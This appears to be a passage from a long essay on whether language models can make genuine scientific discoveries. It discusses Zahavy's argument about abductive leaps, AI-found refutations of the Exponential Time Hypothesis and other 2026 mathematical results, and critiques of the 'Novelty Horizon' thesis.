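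A cutoff in the recent past would avoid the shortage. BrainBench, the test that asked models to predict neuroscience results, in effect used one. But nobody yet knows which recent discoveries will turn out to be as important as relativity.

Researchers can also give a modern model a historical problem with the names replaced. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with a 20-billion-parameter model and five choices between rival explanations, three of them historical and two invented. In each, the model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with the replacements, so it seemed to be recalling history rather than judging the explanations.

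The detailed results are less clear. Even with the names disguised, the model chose Einstein's interpretation over the older ether theory in all 12 trials, perhaps because it still recognised the episode. It also did well on the invented problems when their names were visible, though it can't have remembered those from history books. The experiment had only five problems, so it is mainly a warning that a modern model may succeed on a famous discovery by remembering it.

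### Zahavy's argument about the leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that more old text wouldn't help. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows a leap from sense experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, followed by logical deduction of consequences that can be compared with experience. Zahavy thinks language models can handle everything but the leap. The argument goes roughly like this:

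1. Deduction can't produce the axioms of general relativity, because deduction starts from axioms.
2. Induction needs data that the existing theory predicts badly. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.
3. The axioms must therefore have come from abduction, the invention of an explanation. Einstein got there by imagining what a falling person would feel.
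4. Language models manipulate words without any physical experience to ground them, so they can't make this kind of leap.

Zahavy accepts that models can do some kinds of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* gives the example of a doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease, which a model can also do. But Zahavy thinks a model can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. The proposed remedy is to give AI systems a simulated physical world in which they can act, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable.

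The second step is right about training. Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about 12,000 km at the planet's average distance from the Sun. The network in the orbit experiments recorded positions in bins 2 million km wide, and Mercury would need over 16,000 years to drift by the width of one. A model trained to reduce its average error would gain practically nothing from explaining the extra drift, and adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, would have been an easier way to explain it.

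But a theory can be open to doubt even when its predictions are accurate. In Newton's physics, an object's acceleration under gravity is

a = (m_g / m_i) g

where m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on the object, m_i measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and g is the strength of gravity at that place. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that m_g and m_i are equal to within about one part in a billion. Newton's theory would work just as well if the ratio differed between lead and wood, so it treats their equality as a coincidence. If gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, as Einstein proposed, the two have to be equal. The measurements were therefore evidence for Einstein's idea, although they didn't contradict Newton.

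The record also contained two conflicting theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system searching the literature for contradictions could plausibly find a conflict like this, but rightly says that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it. Still, a model that looks for contradictions in writing isn't limited to reducing its training error, so the lack of an error signal doesn't prevent it from starting on the problem.

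The fourth step has the least support. Zahavy relies on Einstein's recollections of his thinking, which may be accurate but describe only one route to the theory. Falling and the feeling of weight are also among the most thoroughly described experiences in human writing. The paper reports no experiment comparing otherwise similar systems with and without a simulated body, so the claim that models are "structurally incapable" of the leap is a conjecture.

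Recognizing a good idea may be harder than producing a bold one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) agrees with Zahavy that many discoveries come from abduction. It describes a small frontier of conjectures worth considering, with far more falsehoods beyond it, and finds that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. Machina Mirabilis produced its remark about pulses of light among many bad answers, and Hla could tell that this one was promising from knowledge of later physics, which a reader in 1899 would have lacked.

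Recent cases don't settle the argument. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture. According to 张, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the refutation introduced small new abstractions, but added that it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a new approach to quantum gravity after extensive work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind it, while Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced and Peter Woit called the proposal a "publicity stunt". Since Chandrasekaran worked with the model throughout, it is hard to say which of them made any leap.

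Hassabis's version of the test, with its 1911 cutoff, is easier than Zahavy's argument implies. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, so a complete record up to 1911 would include this crucial assumption. A model would still need to connect gravity with curved geometry, which Einstein did in 1912, and then find the right equations. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if it had all of Einstein's assumptions. To test whether a model could come up with the 1907 idea itself, the training text would have to end before that year.

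### What the old record could have implied

Missing a discovery counts against a vintage model only if its training text contained enough evidence for that discovery. The table sorts some later findings on that basis, assuming a complete record in every language.

| Later finding | Cutoff | Already in the record | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity (1905) | 1900 | The laws of electromagnetism; failed attempts to detect Earth's motion through the ether | No essential measurement |
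| Light quanta (1905) | 1900 | The photoelectric effect | Planck's law of heat radiation (late 1900); a 1902 finding that brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy |
| General relativity (1915) | 1911 | Special relativity; the equality of the two masses; the mathematics of curved spaces; Mercury's drift | A test of how much the Sun bends starlight (1919) |
| Turing's theory of computing machines (1936) | 1930 | Mathematical logic | No measurement |
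| Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 | 1930 | He was governor of New York | The result of the 1932 election |

Turing's proofs are the clearest case of implied knowledge because they follow deductively from the definition of his machines, though that definition was itself new. At the other extreme, if a model trained only on text up to 1930 correctly names the president in 1936, its training data must have included a later document or the answer was a guess.

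Special relativity is harder to classify. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had developed an ether theory that, in its final form, made the same predictions as Einstein's. Since no measurement could distinguish the two, the only reasons to prefer Einstein's were ones such as simplicity. A model that arrived at Lorentz's equations would have inferred everything the observations implied, but it would fail a test that required Einstein's account of time.

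The best evidence for light quanta came after Hla's cutoff. A model trained on text from before 1900 could get that evidence only from the prompt, so a good answer would partly reflect what the experimenter chose to include.

General relativity is the most mixed case. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift for decades, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) therefore calls Einstein's explanation of it a postdiction, though an impressive one because he adjusted nothing to make it fit. The theory's real prediction was that light passing the edge of the Sun should bend by an angle of

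δ = 4GM / (c²R)

where G is the constant of gravity, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. In 1911, Einstein himself had predicted only about half that amount. A model that had faithfully learned the physics of 1911 would have repeated the mistake, and reasoning from the old texts could at best have shown that the larger value was a serious possibility.

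Astronomers settled the question by photographing stars during the solar eclipse of 1919. The Einstein Test's rules would allow a system to request such photographs, since the technique existed at the time, but the system would first have to infer that starlight near the Sun was worth measuring.

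## Open mathematical problems that AI has solved

Mathematical questions rarely require new measurements. Astronomers had to photograph an eclipse to find out how much the Sun bends starlight, because nothing written by 1911 settled the question, but a theorem follows from axioms and definitions that appear in textbooks. A model's training data therefore implies the theorem even if nobody has proved it. This alone means little, because someone can know the axioms without knowing everything that follows from them (the problem of logical omniscience). People still need to find the derivation, and in 2026 AI systems found derivations that people had been seeking for decades.

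The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is the most useful case because most researchers in the field believed the hypothesis and many papers relied on it.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Every variable is either true or false, and each condition, or clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or":

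(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Here, making x and y true satisfies all three clauses. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which is over 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better algorithms need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.39n). Many problems outside logic can be translated into 3-SAT, so its difficulty matters for them too.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), holds that the best possible exponent approaches n as the maximum clause length increases.

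Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The O hides a constant. Ignoring that constant and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is the following fraction of n:

| Number of variables n | log log n / √(log n) |
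|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.50 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 |

The fraction falls very slowly, but it eventually drops below any proposed c. The hypothesis is therefore false, and so is SETH, which implies it.

### Two refutations on the same day

OpenAI announced its result on 26 October 2026, with a paper and a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anthropic released its own refutation later that day. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Fourteen million tokens is around 10 million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

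"No human input" describes only the search for the algorithm. People had stated the problem precisely 27 years earlier, and anyone in the field could have told the model the problem was worth solving. Swanson had no such help with fish oil. The success also came from one of many attempts. Three weeks before it, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and its system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes.

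Anthropic's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments by turning the formula into a different problem. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calls it the clique sum. Take K nodes, and let every pair of nodes share a string of bits. Each node a has a table W_a that gives a number for every combination of the strings it shares. The task is to compute

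Z = Σ Π W_a(strings at a)

where the product runs over the nodes and the sum over all possible strings. With three nodes, this amounts to multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal, and there are well-known ways to do that faster than trying every combination.

For larger K, the algorithm replaces the sum with an exactly equal combination of easier sums, some added and some subtracted. It then merges nodes into groups and repeats the process on the groups. Each extra level squares the number of nodes the method can handle, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent per bit by 1/√2. After t levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2ᵗ and the exponent per bit has shrunk by a factor of √(2ᵗ). The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√(log K), which produces the square root in the running time.

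Nobody will ever run this algorithm on a real problem. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's bound beats the best older algorithms for general 3-SAT only above 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and lowered this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can gain anything through this route below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better engineering won't make the method practical.

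### How people and computers checked it

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, whether the proof was written by a professor or by a language model that makes mistakes. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, but they can do this by reading the statement and its definitions without reading the proof. OpenAI's Lean proof, for example, establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

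Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, reviewed it, and compared it with the printed version. This is a fair objection to the printed paper, which might not match the formal proof in every detail. It is much weaker against the theorem, because Lean checked the proof mechanically in addition to the review by other copies of Claude.

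Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that is easier to follow but doesn't achieve the best running time. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For this result, the experts are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT.

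Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he would have preferred a human to find the refutation (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). People who solve a problem can also share the thinking that led them there, and he thinks this is often more valuable than the solution.

### A conclusion that most of the literature assumed was false

The model's training data probably contained a lot of text that treated the hypothesis as true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that "hundreds if not thousands" of published results depend on it. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the refutation could affect about 50 of his papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

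Someone can prove that a problem is hard if the hypothesis holds without taking a position on whether it does, and some researchers, including Williams, doubted it in print. But the general opinion was clearly that the hypothesis was true, and a model that only pooled its sources, as the chess models did, would have repeated that opinion.

The reasons for such beliefs were often weak. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old note about similar conjectures. One is that no algorithm can solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, substantially faster than the known one. The note supports this with the writer's own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which the writer admits is "not mathematical evidence".

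Failed attempts to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis were even weaker evidence for it than they seemed. The new algorithms outperform older ones only on formulas too large for anyone to write down, so decades of experience with real formulas would have looked the same whether the hypothesis was true or false. Induction from the published record made the hypothesis seem probable, even though its falsity followed deductively from definitions in the same record.

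The hypothesis was also unusually vulnerable to this sort of attack because it says that no algorithm of a certain kind exists. A single example is enough to refute it, whereas a proof would have had to rule out every possible algorithm.

Much of the work that relied on the hypothesis can be repaired. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it. If a translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into another problem of size about s^b, the older assumption rules out algorithms for that problem that take

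2^(N^(1/b − ε))

steps, where N is the size of the new problem. For example, finding a route that visits every point of a planar network exactly once has b = 2. The refuted hypothesis ruled out anything substantially faster than 2^(√N), and the older one still rules out 2^(N^0.49). Some finer results are lost, because the older assumption can't distinguish running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor.

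Fortnow points out that a result may be true even if the assumption behind it was false. For instance, the new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Forgotten proofs and new ones

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in print. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the Erdős problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

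These solutions were already written down, but hardly anyone remembered them, like the German report on magnesium and migraine. Finding them was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics. But finding them shows that a model can search well, and is little evidence of whether it can work out something that no document states.

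A proof checker can't show whether a proof is new, because it accepts any valid proof. Judging that takes someone who knows the literature, and for an obscure Erdős problem, perhaps nobody knows all of it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much more likely to be new, because an earlier one would have been famous, and the people who proposed the hypothesis were still working on it. Williams said he felt vindicated and Paturi said he was surprised, which would be odd if the result had been available for years.

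### Three more results from November

A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns how many entries of a long input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote on his blog in November 2026 that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof assistant Lean has also checked it.

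OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, also with a proof in Lean. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, you can get from any corner of a polyhedron to any other along a path of edges no longer than some fixed polynomial in the number of flat sides. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who had long worked on the problem, announced on his blog in November that the conjecture is false. Like the October result, this one disproved a general claim, so a suitable family of polyhedra was enough.

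The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude and released the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, on 20 November. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis.

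People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He steered it towards certain approaches, and by the final stages it was far ahead of him. He doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can fully explain why.

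Most mathematicians had expected that answer, so in this case the model confirmed a view already present in its sources. It is also less certain that nobody had a proof before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. If his argument is correct, at least one person already knew that the hypothesis was true, though his draft was unfinished.

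### Rewards for being right

Next-token prediction does little to train a model to refute a hypothesis that its training documents assume. Developers of reasoning models therefore add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common version, attempt i changes the weights in proportion to

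(rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the group, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it counts for +7/8 and each failure for −1/8. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. The model can also learn a way of reasoning that is rare in its training text, if that reasoning produces correct answers.

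If all eight attempts fail, every term is zero and the model learns nothing. It needs some initial chance of success, which comes largely from the text it was trained on.

Search makes use of the same chance when the model tackles a new problem. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a valid proof and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

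1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a valid proof, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. This approach works only if something can identify the valid proof, which Lean can do. A reader in 1899 would have had no comparable way to check the answers of Machina Mirabilis. Checking Swanson's candidate treatments required clinical trials that took months or years.

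Written reasoning also allows far more steps than a single forward pass. Over 14 million tokens, a model can try an approach, find the flaw, write down what it learned and start again. Anthropic's account doesn't describe how the model that refuted the hypothesis was trained, so it is uncertain how much each method contributed. But a model that produced an algorithm only after writing millions of tokens probably hadn't learned the complete algorithm during training.

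### What the training data contributed

A program could in principle find all of these theorems by listing every valid proof from the axioms, shortest first, but this would take far too long. The mathematical literature makes the search manageable because it contains techniques that have worked before and concepts that shorten long arguments.

Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including three works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems remote from logic puzzles. The algorithm also relies on sparsification, which splits a formula with too many clauses into many formulas with fewer clauses each. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed sparsification to show how much would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it later helped refute that hypothesis.

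OpenAI had announced an earlier proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Experts who studied it also recognised much of it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that it uses many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. He says the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis looks completely different at first glance.

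So at least some of these proofs look like Swanson's links, except that they combine many more pieces and their steps are certain instead of probable. It will be easier to judge whether any of them contains the kind of new concept that Zahavy thinks language models can't invent once people have worked through the 17 million lines.

### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon*, argue that language models can't get beyond their training distribution at all. On their account, a task is out of reach if it meets any of three conditions:

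- It requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples.
- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't encode.
- It requires information from after the end of the training data.

Researchers tested this on a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. A language model wrote scripts to generate measurements, first from basic facts about the circuit and then from the full experimental procedure. The researchers compared the results with real measurements.

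The generated data was clearly fake. In the real data, resistance differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms because of sensor error. In the generated data, the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error, so the script had evidently calculated one quantity from the others. Even with the full procedure, all the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

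The experiment supports a narrow but important claim, that a model can't supply measurements nobody has made. No document implies the exact errors of one sensor on one afternoon. But this limit follows from the data processing inequality and applies equally to a physicist who has never seen the circuit. The other failures look more avoidable, since textbooks explain how diodes behave and adding independent sensor noise to a simulation takes a line or two of code. The experiment covered only one circuit, so it can't establish a permanent limit on what language models can do.

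The first condition is also much too broad. In a space with many dimensions, almost any new example falls outside the convex hull of the old ones, because the number of random examples needed to surround it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language models routinely handle new sentences, so being outside the hull doesn't make a task impossible.

The argument doesn't apply to proofs, because they need no missing measurements. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on the date, so a model whose training data ended in 2025 already had everything that a refutation in 2026 would logically require. The rules of inference are in the data, and a checker can apply them to a proof unlike any in the training text. Kimuya and colleagues could reply that the new 3-SAT algorithm lies within the horizon because it is built from known mathematics. In that case, a discovery within the horizon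 overturned a 27-year-old belief, so the horizon no longer supports their conclusion that models can't make genuine discoveries.

### A gluon formula and the need for measurement

A result from February 2026 is on the border between mathematics and physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict how they scatter by calculating a number called an amplitude for each possible collision. In the simplest approximation, textbook arguments gave an amplitude of zero when one gluon has negative helicity (a kind of spin direction) and all the others have positive helicity. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Alfredo Guevara and colleagues showed that this amplitude can be nonzero when the particles' momenta line up in a special way.

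The physicists had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the expressions were getting unmanageable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it with standard methods.

All of this follows from the equations of the theory, so it didn't need experimental confirmation. An experiment would have been difficult anyway, because the special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. OpenAI's October release included a larger result of the same type, a proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports. Such a proof establishes that a theory is mathematically sound,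 but it can't establish that real particles obey it. Physicists learned that they do from decades of collisions in accelerators. They also had to measure the strength of the strong force, because the equations allow many values.
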